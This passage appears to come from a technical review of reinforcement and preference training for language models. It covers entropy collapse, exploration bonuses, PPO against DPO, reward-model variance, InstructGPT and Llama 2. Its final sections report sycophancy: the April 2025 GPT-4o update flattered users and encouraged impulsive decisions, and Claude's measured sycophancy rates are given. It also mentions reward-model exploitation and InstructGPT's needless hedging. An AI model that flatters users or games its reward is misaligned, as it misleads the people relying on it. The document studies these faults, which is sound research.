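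Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, explain why the variety shrinks. Entropy, H, measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over the possible next tokens. They show that a small increase in one token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H) and raises it if the probability is below. With three tokens at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, H is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.45, so rewarding the first token lowers entropy and rewarding either of the others raises it. Most of the correct answers a policy samples are ones it already gives often, so rewarding them mostly lowers entropy.

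Prompts where correct answers are rare but possible should be most at risk. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls these boundary prompts. It uses an idealised model with one wrong and one correct kind of answer to show that training can converge on the wrong kind before a correct answer is sampled. If the correct kind has a probability of 3%, for example, 78% of groups of eight sampled answers will not contain it.

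A policy can become more concentrated even when the reward carries no information. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its mathematics scores rose, as other researchers had found. With random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, it hardly improved on one benchmark and got worse on another. After training with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, the output distribution of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, became slightly more concentrated, but its GSM8K score fell from 86% to about 32%. A higher pass@1 after training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward, at least when the set of prompts is narrow and the model already tends to be right.

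One proposed remedy is the ProRL recipe (2025), which combines longer training with reference resets, which in theory can preserve response coverage. A test of this recipe needs to track pass@k at large k as well as pass@1, because pass@256 fell during training in the runs that Yue and colleagues followed.

### Answers that run out of room

Coverage does not always fall. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with DAPO. For each of 120 competition problems, they drew 256 answers of at most 4,096 tokens each.

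| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, starting model | 0.080 | 0.512 | 8.5% |
| 1.7B, trained | 0.104 | 0.483 | 0.6% |
| 4B, starting model | 0.144 | 0.633 | 21.6% |
| 4B, trained | 0.229 | 0.642 | 1.2% |

Pass@256 fell for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger one. Dilkes and colleagues attribute much of this difference to answer length. Before training, the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, hit the length limit in more than a fifth of its answers, and training taught it to finish in time. That improvement could easily hide a loss of variety. The smaller model's pass@256 fell even though it also learned to finish in time.

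The changes are also small. The fall at 1.7 billion parameters was three or four problems out of 120, and the rise at 4 billion was a single problem, each measured on one trained model. These results show that the answer limit has to be generous before a change in pass@k is useful evidence about coverage, but they don't show that larger models avoid such a fall.

Dilkes and colleagues tested a method that adds a general hint to some of the training prompts, such as asking what symmetry the problem has. The model writes eight answers to each problem, five with a different hint each and three with no hint. It learns from the rewards and also learns to reproduce the correct hinted answers without the hint. At 1.7 billion parameters, this raised average pass@1 on five benchmarks from 0.244 to 0.256 over five runs. At 4 billion parameters, the method scored 0.345 over three runs, below plain DAPO's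 0.361. Before training, the hints raised the smaller model's pass@256 from 0.512 to 0.544 but lowered the larger model's from 0.633 to 0.558, so the larger model had no new solutions to learn from. Developers could compare pass@256 with and without hints before training.

### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

Other methods pay the policy a bonus for variety. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, turn each answer into a vector h by averaging the network's last-layer activations over its tokens. For a group of answers to the same prompt, they add up the matrices hhᵀ, plus a small constant on the diagonal, to get Σ. Each answer then earns its ordinary reward plus a multiple of

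hᵀΣ⁻¹h

The bonus has the same form as the square of the coverage coefficient that Zhu and colleagues used for comparisons. If seven of eight answers have the same vector and the eighth answer's vector is at right angles to it, each of the seven gets a bonus of about 1/7 and the eighth gets about 1.

Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the bonus. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. On two easier benchmarks the reduction in attempts was larger, up to about thirteenfold. The bonus also removed the usual loss at large k, so the trained model matched or beat its starting model there. Its answers were less probable under the starting model than the GRPO model's, which suggests that it was doing more than repeating answers the starting model already favoured. This lower probability is better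 evidence of new behaviour than a higher pass@1, although improbable answers do not always contain new ideas.

Song, Kempe and Munos tested a bonus that depends only on the final answer. This is practical for mathematics problems because even a large sample contained fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average. An answer that has appeared N times for a question gets a bonus of 1/√N. This helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test scores, perhaps because it kept leading them to repeat answers already marked wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances, zero for the fourth and negative after that. Over three runs, this version beat plain GRPO on nearly all test measures up to k = 32.

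In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) give a bonus for unusual answers only when the answers are correct. For prompts that the model hardly ever solves, they keep the beginning of a failed solution and let the model continue from there. They choose the beginning during which the model was least uncertain about its next token. Some beginning must have at least an average chance of leading to a correct answer, and a good choice can make success much more frequent.

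With Qwen3-1.7B, *ExTra* averaged 52.0% at pass@1 and 73.2% at pass@16 over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.1% and 66.4% for GRPO. Restarting from failed solutions without the bonus lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points, so most of the benefit depended on keeping the answers varied. The gains were smaller on a second model with 1.5 billion parameters, at 1.0 and 2.6 points. Sixteen attempts are too few to test the crossover that Yue and colleagues found, which often appeared only with many more attempts.

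The models trained with these bonuses have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to much larger models. The bonuses are also safer with a checker than with a reward model. Rewarding variety encourages unfamiliar answers, which a reward model scores least reliably, but a checker still marks the wrong ones as wrong.

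## Experiments on preference data: methods, data volume and repeat runs

Human preferences have no known true reward and no automatic way to check answers, so nobody can measure how far a policy is from the best one. Researchers can instead compare training methods. PPO with a learned reward model and DPO have the same regularised optimum if they learn the same reward. If both methods reached it, policies trained on the same comparisons from the same starting model would be equally good. A difference in quality means that at least one method missed the optimum or that the two learned different rewards.

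### PPO and DPO on the same comparisons

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of assistant replies. They scored the models' answers with a reward model that was not used in training. The starting model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. Iterative DPO, which generates new answers and labels them with a learned reward model, scored 0.678. When GPT-4 compared PPO's answers with those of plain DPO, PPO won 42% of the time and lost 30%.

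The gap was much wider on SafeRLHF, a set of about 30,000 expert comparisons covering helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues began with a model trained on Alpaca, a public set of example answers, then repeated the experiment after training the model further on SafeRLHF's safe answers. The scores came from the dataset's own evaluation models.

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
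|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | None | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| Alpaca | DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| Alpaca | PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| Alpaca and safe answers | DPO | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Alpaca and safe answers | PPO | 4.47 | 99.6% |

DPO did better when the starting model already wrote answers like those in the comparisons, as its coverage requirement would suggest. But PPO stayed well ahead from both starting points. (The paper's headline table is a less even comparison. Its DPO figures for Llama 2 match those of a run without the pairs in which both answers were safe, and those pairs teach helpfulness. A run that kept them scored 2.46 for helpfulness, with 80.8% safe answers.)

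Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on five datasets of up to 60,908 comparisons, using the same labels for both methods. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks, on which the starting model averaged 56.8.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | PPO's lead in coding | PPO's lead in truthfulness |
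|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 1.7 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 6.6 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points, a significant difference at the 5% level in a paired t-test. The choice of dataset mattered far more, with DPO's average score ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

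Policies with similar average scores can also behave very differently. On Nectar, the two methods' averages are only 0.3 points apart, but the PPO policy is much better at coding and much less truthful than the other policy. These differences are too large for the two methods to have found the same optimum.

None of these benchmarks measures how well a policy satisfies the people who made the comparisons. Training on Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. If so, PPO may have scored higher on safety because it learned their preferences less well.

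PPO also came out ahead when Ivison and colleagues switched to Llama 3 8B, with an average of 64.9 against 64.1 for DPO. (Their text says that DPO did better, but their table shows the opposite.)

### Why online training can win

PPO differs from DPO in its optimiser and in training on fresh answers. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, separated these two differences by using DPO as the optimiser throughout. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline policy learned directly from human comparisons. For the online policy, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and ran DPO on the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest. This used no additional human judgements.

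Judged by GPT-4o, the online policies still had win rates about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline policies trained for the same number of steps. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. In the simplest case, the objective rewards entropy instead of penalising KL divergence, and every reward function that the reward model can express is the log-probability of some policy:

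reward of an answer = log(policy's probability of that answer)

Fitting the reward model then amounts to choosing a policy π. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), so it is also π. Offline training maximises the same likelihood over the same policies, so it finds π too. A second theorem covers the usual KL penalty, provided the network can represent the optimum. Both theorems assume exact optimisation, but they hold for any number of comparisons.

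In the experiment, the reward model and the policy had nearly the same architecture and started from the same checkpoint, so the conditions on what the networks can express roughly held. Swamy and colleagues examined five possible reasons for the gap and found that none was enough to explain it.

| Possible reason | Evidence that it is not enough |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own answers is more informative | A reward model trained on the same comparisons supplies that feedback |
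| Online training stays closer to the starting model | Both versions used the same penalty |
| More samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online training data hardly changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still helped when all the compared answers came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs an explanation of its own |

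Swamy and colleagues don't claim to have ruled these factors out completely. They prefer the explanation that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. A fairly simple rule may separate good summaries from bad ones, while a policy has to get dozens of successive tokens right. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will need less data to learn a good rule than an offline learner needs to learn a good policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules.

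If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. With two-word summaries, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. It disappeared when ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with one particular human summary, replaced human preferences. A model has to know the human summary to judge by that measure, and a model that knows the summary could write it out.

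The ROUGE-L result may have another explanation. A reward model has no access to the human-written summary of a post outside its training data, so its scores were probably inaccurate, and nobody would expect online training with a poor reward model to help. The test with two-word summaries is therefore better evidence, although it covers only one task and GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results. Nobody has directly measured how complex the learned rewards and policies are.

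Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between offline DPO and the online policy to vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the best policy. But the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data up to the full dataset. Offline DPO therefore produced worse summaries than were possible with the same comparisons. It is unknown how much better a summariser could be than the online policy.

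### How trained policies rank preferred answers

A policy can also be checked against the comparisons themselves. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They also worked out what an ideal learner would achieve. Dividing the regularised optimum's probabilities for the two answers cancels Z and leaves

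ideal odds = starting odds × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

where α is the share of raters who prefer the first answer. If three quarters of raters prefer it and β is 0.1, the second factor is 3^10, or about 59,000. The ideal learner would then correct the starting model's ranking unless that model had favoured the rejected answer by more than 59,000 to one.

Chen and colleagues compared four public models with this ideal on AlpacaFarm, a set of comparisons with several raters' votes. The ideal figures below are medians over a range of values of β.

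| Model | Accuracy | Ideal | Accuracy, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Even after the adjustment, the models are only slightly better than guessing, which would get 50%. The unadjusted figures are lower partly because raters tend to prefer longer answers, and every extra token reduces an answer's total probability.

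The ideal figures are probably too high, because a few raters can easily agree by chance. If each of four raters has a 75% chance of preferring an answer, all four will choose it 32% of the time. When all the raters agree, the formula gives infinite odds, which would outweigh any starting model, so it turns a moderate preference into a certain one. (Chen and colleagues replace an α of 1 with a slightly smaller number.)

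Chen and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. By the time Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

The DPO loss makes this possible. If the starting model favours the rejected answer by c on the log scale, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair is at most

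log(1 + exp(−βc))

The loss on every pair starts at 0.693. With β at 0.1, it has to fall to 0.644 when c is 1, to 0.313 when c is 10 and to 0.007 when c is 50. c can easily be large. If the preferred answer has one extra sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one half, that sentence adds 14 to c.

Even the optimal policy can leave a pair uncorrected, so an uncorrected pair doesn't always mean that training failed. When raters split three to one and β is 0.1, the optimal policy corrects the ranking only if c is below 11. HH-RLHF records only one rater's choice for each pair, so nobody can work out how many of its pairs the optimal policy would correct.

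Higher ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better answers, either. Early in DPO training, Pythia's ranking accuracy and its GPT-4-judged win rate rose together. Later, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the two answers in each pair further apart eventually damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

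### What more data buys

Extra comparisons and extra prompts for policy training have different effects, and the prompts need no human labels.

The number of comparisons in a dataset is a poor guide to its value. In the DPO experiments by Ivison and colleagues, HelpSteer's 9,270 comparisons produced an average benchmark score of 58.0, and HH-RLHF's 158,530 produced 58.1. Half a million comparisons derived from Reddit votes produced 56.9, hardly better than no preference training. The best result, 61.0, came from UltraFeedback, whose 60,908 comparisons are based on a language model's separate ratings of several qualities of each answer.

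Adding good data to a reward model's training set did not reliably improve the policy. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of six datasets, then used each model for PPO and for best-of-16 sampling from the starting model.

| Reward model | Gain from best-of-16 | PPO policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 7.3 | 61.6 |
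| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 9.5 | 61.8 |

The largest reward model trained on UltraFeedback almost doubled the gain from best-of-16, but it raised the PPO policy's average by only 0.6 points. Most of that increase came from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, where the score rose from 53 to 58. The best-of-16 and PPO results cover different sets of benchmarks, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable. Still, PPO evidently did not turn most of the reward model's improvement into a better policy.

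Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tested data volume more systematically, with GLM models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. They trained reward models on 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 sampled solutions each. Best-of-N scores improved almost steadily as the training data grew from an eighth of the questions to the full set, with no clear plateau. For the same total number of solutions, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question. But the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to preferences, on which raters disagree. In the simulations by Aouad and colleagues, where the labels were comparisons, the gain from more data grew very slowly.

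More prompts for policy training helped much less. Hou and colleagues collected over 200,000 prompts and tracked the policy as PPO trained it on them. Its scores on mathematics and programming benchmarks rose quickly at first and then almost levelled off, although the reward model's scores for its answers kept rising. Sampling more answers per prompt helped up to a point, and most of the gain came from going from one answer to four.

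The improvement also shrank as the policy grew. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the average reasoning score by 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9 for the largest one. Larger models may have less to gain on these benchmarks. Hou and colleagues think reward-model errors probably cause the general plateau.

A later study also found that more prompts are not always better. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts. In that case, the lack of improvement reflects the quality of the extra data and does not show that the policy had reached its optimum.

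### Reward models that differ only by chance

If the comparisons determined the reward, retraining with a new random seed would give much the same reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with 25 reward models for each of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five versions of a T5 language model from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times. All 25 models for a task learned from the same data.

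The reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data. For assistant replies, the 25 models with 3 billion parameters averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when each model chose the best of 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. Each model scored its own choice well above the scores the other models gave it. This overrating persisted in the larger models.

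During PPO on summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the current policy and ranked them with the reward models. The rankings agreed less as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, because the policy moved towards answers unlike those in the preference data. Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed most.

Even perfect optimisation would give different policies, because each reward model has its own regularised optimum. The data didn't contain enough information to choose between the reward models. The optimisation target therefore depends on the seed, which is more direct evidence against the strong reading than a weak optimiser would be.

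Combining reward models helps, as Coste and colleagues also found. Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they shared one, but they still failed where all the members made the same mistake. For example, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for general quality wrote ones that were too long.

### PPO implementation details

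Robot experiments had shown that published implementations of the same algorithm can score very differently. Xu and colleagues checked this for language models by adding three features to a basic version of PPO. Advantage normalisation rescales how much better or worse than expected each answer did. Larger batches make the updates less noisy. With a moving reference, the model that anchors the KL penalty gradually follows the policy. They tested each version on HH-RLHF and on APPS, a set of programming problems where tests supply the reward and a model has five attempts.

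| Version, each adding to the one above | HH-RLHF score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

On APPS, basic PPO made the programming model worse, but PPO with added implementation details did not. On HH-RLHF those details hardly mattered, and even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611, so the details don't explain PPO's lead there. The moving reference helped mainly on programming, where the reward was correct. This fits the theory of reference resets, which also assumes a correct reward.

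*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that a careful implementation, using Pythia models of several sizes, closely reproduced the gains in OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts. This supports the weak reading, because the improvement did not depend on one laboratory's code, but the result doesn't show how much better the summaries could have been.

Few experiments repeat the whole process. Swamy and colleagues used three seeds for their main results, and Chen and colleagues used three for each model they trained. The tables that compare PPO with DPO in the two 2024 papers give one score for each method and dataset, with no range over seeds. A consistent lead across five datasets is some evidence against luck, but a difference of 0.1 points on one of them could easily be chance.

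### What learning curves would add

A run with a final score of 60 could have been still improving, have levelled off, or have peaked at 66 and declined, and a learning curve would show which. In the curves from Hou and colleagues, the reward model's score and the benchmark scores did not level off together, which is also relevant to a question that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick raised.

Different abilities can peak at different times, so one evaluation is not enough to decide when to stop training. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, scores on AlpacaEval kept improving while scores fell on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and IFEval, a test of following exact instructions.

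A flat curve does not prove convergence. Policy gradient training can stay on a plateau for thousands of steps, as in the toy run by Huang and colleagues, and two optimisers can stop at similar scores with different policies. Hou and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in four settings, and the average scores were within 0.3 points of each other in each one, but GRPO moved the model further from its starting point and led to longer answers.

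Best-of-N sampling provides a stricter test of convergence. For N = 16, its KL divergence from the starting model is at most 1.84, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is at most 0.18 points. The average score of the best of 16 answers, minus 0.18, is therefore a lower bound on the regularised optimum's penalised score. A trained policy with a lower penalised score has not converged to that optimum, even if its curve is flat. Hou and colleagues plotted a similar comparison using benchmark scores, and their PPO policies improved much less than best-of-N with the same reward model.

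The formula for the regularised optimum implies that the reward minus β × log(policy's probability / starting probability) is the same for every answer to a prompt, which provides another test. In the three-answer example with β = 1, this quantity is about 0.56 for A, B and C at the optimum, but 0, 1 and 2 for the starting model. Developers could sample a few answers per prompt during training and plot how much the quantity varies. Large variation would show that training had not reached the optimum, but small variation would be weaker evidence that it had, because the sample could leave out an excellent answer that the policy almost never gives.

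## Evidence from deployed assistants

Companies that release chat models can show that a new model is better than an old one, but they can't show how close it is to the best policy without knowing the true reward. Their reports are therefore mainly useful for testing the weak reading, that preference training improves on the starting model. The InstructGPT paper is the classic example of such a report.

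### Gains and losses in InstructGPT

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help train GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, to follow instructions. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and used PPO to train the policy on 31,000 unlabelled prompts.

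The contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, so the reward model had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs to learn from. The pairs overlap so much that this number overstates the information in them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

The best-known result is that the contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations and preferences, and GPT-3 on neither, so a fairer test of preference training compares InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the demonstrations. InstructGPT won that comparison 73% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the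 policy had not just learned the tastes of a few people.

PPO also lowered the model's scores below GPT-3's on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing the PPO updates with updates that raise the probability of ordinary pretraining text. The contractors liked the answers just as much, and HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on the other three. A heavier KL penalty worked less well, lowering the reward considerably and never fully restoring the SQuAD and DROP scores.

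These losses are consistent with successful optimisation. The training prompts came mostly from customers, and only about 18% of the customers' requests involved classification or answering questions, so the objective put little weight on those skills. Adding pretraining text changed the objective, so the two versions of InstructGPT have different optimal policies.

Ouyang and colleagues also describe two faults that seem to have different causes, though they did not test their explanation for either. InstructGPT offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The researchers suspect that too few training prompts contained false premises, which would be a problem of data coverage. When asked what happens when a fast cannonball hits a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told the contractors to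 reward humility, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging. More comparisons would help with the first fault but could make the second worse unless the instructions also changed.

The contractors were also instructed to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even a policy that was optimal for the training labels might therefore not have been the best in the evaluation.

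### Llama 2's weekly batches

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models trained on demonstrations, and some came from PPO policies. Meta did much more to keep its data up to date. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice.

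Before training each new version of the assistant, Meta collected a batch of comparisons of the latest version's answers. It did this because each version gave different kinds of answers, and a reward model can quickly become inaccurate on answers unlike those it learned from. With one fixed dataset, later versions might have exploited the reward model, as some of the Atari agents did.

Meta never trained a version of Llama 2 on the same number of comparisons collected all at once, so the results don't prove that a fixed dataset would have failed. Later versions had more data as well as fresher data. To check for overoptimisation, Touvron and colleagues also scored the models with a separate reward model trained on public datasets. They found that the two rewards had not diverged, and they think the repeated updates may have helped. The controlled experiments on retraining reward models make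 this plausible.

Collecting fresh comparisons did not prevent every loss of ability. For most of the project, Meta used rejection sampling, which trains the model to imitate the answers picked by best-of-N. Meta added PPO only towards the end. The third version was trained only on answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

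The accuracy of Meta's reward model was still rising with the number of comparisons when data collection ended, although Meta had more than forty times as many comparisons as InstructGPT had ranked prompts. The final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs. Agreement was 80.7% when annotators called one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference. Some of the disagreement is noise that no reward model could predict, so these figures don't measure how far the model was from a perfect one.

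The PPO runs were also short, lasting between 200 and 400 iterations of 512 answers each, or about 100,000 to 200,000 answers. Meta used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Stopping this way is sensible if the reward model has errors, but it means Meta wasn't trying to reach the optimum of its own objective.

In human comparisons on about 4,000 prompts, the largest Llama 2 chat model won against ChatGPT 36% and tied 31.5% of the time. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks. The model was competitive with ChatGPT, but both could be far from the optimal policy.

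### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the problem. The next day it began rolling back to the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

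OpenAI published two accounts within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

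The update generally did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before release. OpenAI then A/B tested it with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

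The A/B test was not independent of the training, because the update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's A/B tests also use this kind of rating, along with preferences between answers and usage patterns. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings would make the model more agreeable, which would also improve its A/B results.

### Why the updated model flattered users

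The simplest explanation is that training improved the policy on the wrong reward. Suppose that a frank reply and a flattering reply start out equally likely, β is 0.1, and the reward is a weighted average of two signals. The primary signal scores the frank reply one point higher, while the ratings signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. A second change, such as a memory feature that allows more personal flattery, raises that lead to three points. These numbers are invented, but they show how two harmless changes can do harm together:

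| Weight on ratings | Flattery's lead in ratings | Frank reply's lead in combined reward | Optimal probability of the frank reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.3 | 3 | −0.2 | 12% |

With either change alone, the frank reply still scores higher than the flattering one, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. Together, the changes make flattery the usual answer, even if both signals are measured without error and the optimiser works perfectly. OpenAI's account fits this pattern, but the company has not published the scores needed to confirm it.

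Too little data is a less convincing explanation, at least for the ratings. ChatGPT's users could supply a huge number of them, and more ratings of the same kind would only measure users' liking for agreement more precisely. The ratings lacked information about later effects. Without it, a reply that pleases a user today and harms them next month can still earn a high reward. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

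However, the primary signal may have been based on too little relevant data. If it came from a reward model trained on few comparisons between frank and flattering replies, the model could have scored frank replies too weakly to offset a new signal. OpenAI does not say how it produced the primary signal or how much data it used.

Faulty evaluation contributed to the release, since OpenAI acknowledges that it had no deployment test for sycophancy. But a missing test doesn't explain why the model became sycophantic, so either of the other explanations could also be true.

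The public record isn't enough to establish what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, so the return to normal behaviour doesn't show which one mattered. OpenAI could test the effect of the ratings signal by training a version without it and measuring that version's sycophancy. It could also score replies from both versions with the combined reward. If the flattering version scored higher, training had increased a flawed reward, though the policy might still have been far from that reward's optimum.

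Two years earlier, Casper and colleagues had warned that cost pressures would lead companies to collect feedback from product users, which could bias the data. They also noted that pretrained models can be sycophantic before any RLHF, and that it was unclear how much RLHF adds to this. Comparing GPT-4o before and after the update doesn't show how much, because both versions had been through reinforcement learning.

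### Training against sycophancy

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI then scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o.

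This supports the weak reading, since the behaviour improved after OpenAI rewarded the improvement. But GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't credit the whole reduction to the new reward. OpenAI also doesn't say in the card whether the test used the same scoring method as the training. If it did, the policy could have learned to avoid what that method detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but argues that targeting one bad behaviour may make it subtler and harder for users to notice.

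In 2026 Anthropic drew on a sample of a million conversations and used an automatic classifier to measure how often its assistant, Claude, was sycophantic when people asked for personal guidance. According to the report, quoted in Willison (2026), the classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

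The sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models*. Anthropic, quoted in the article, thinks that training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral when a user objects and has told only one side of the story. This explanation links the fault to training, but it is again a hypothesis.

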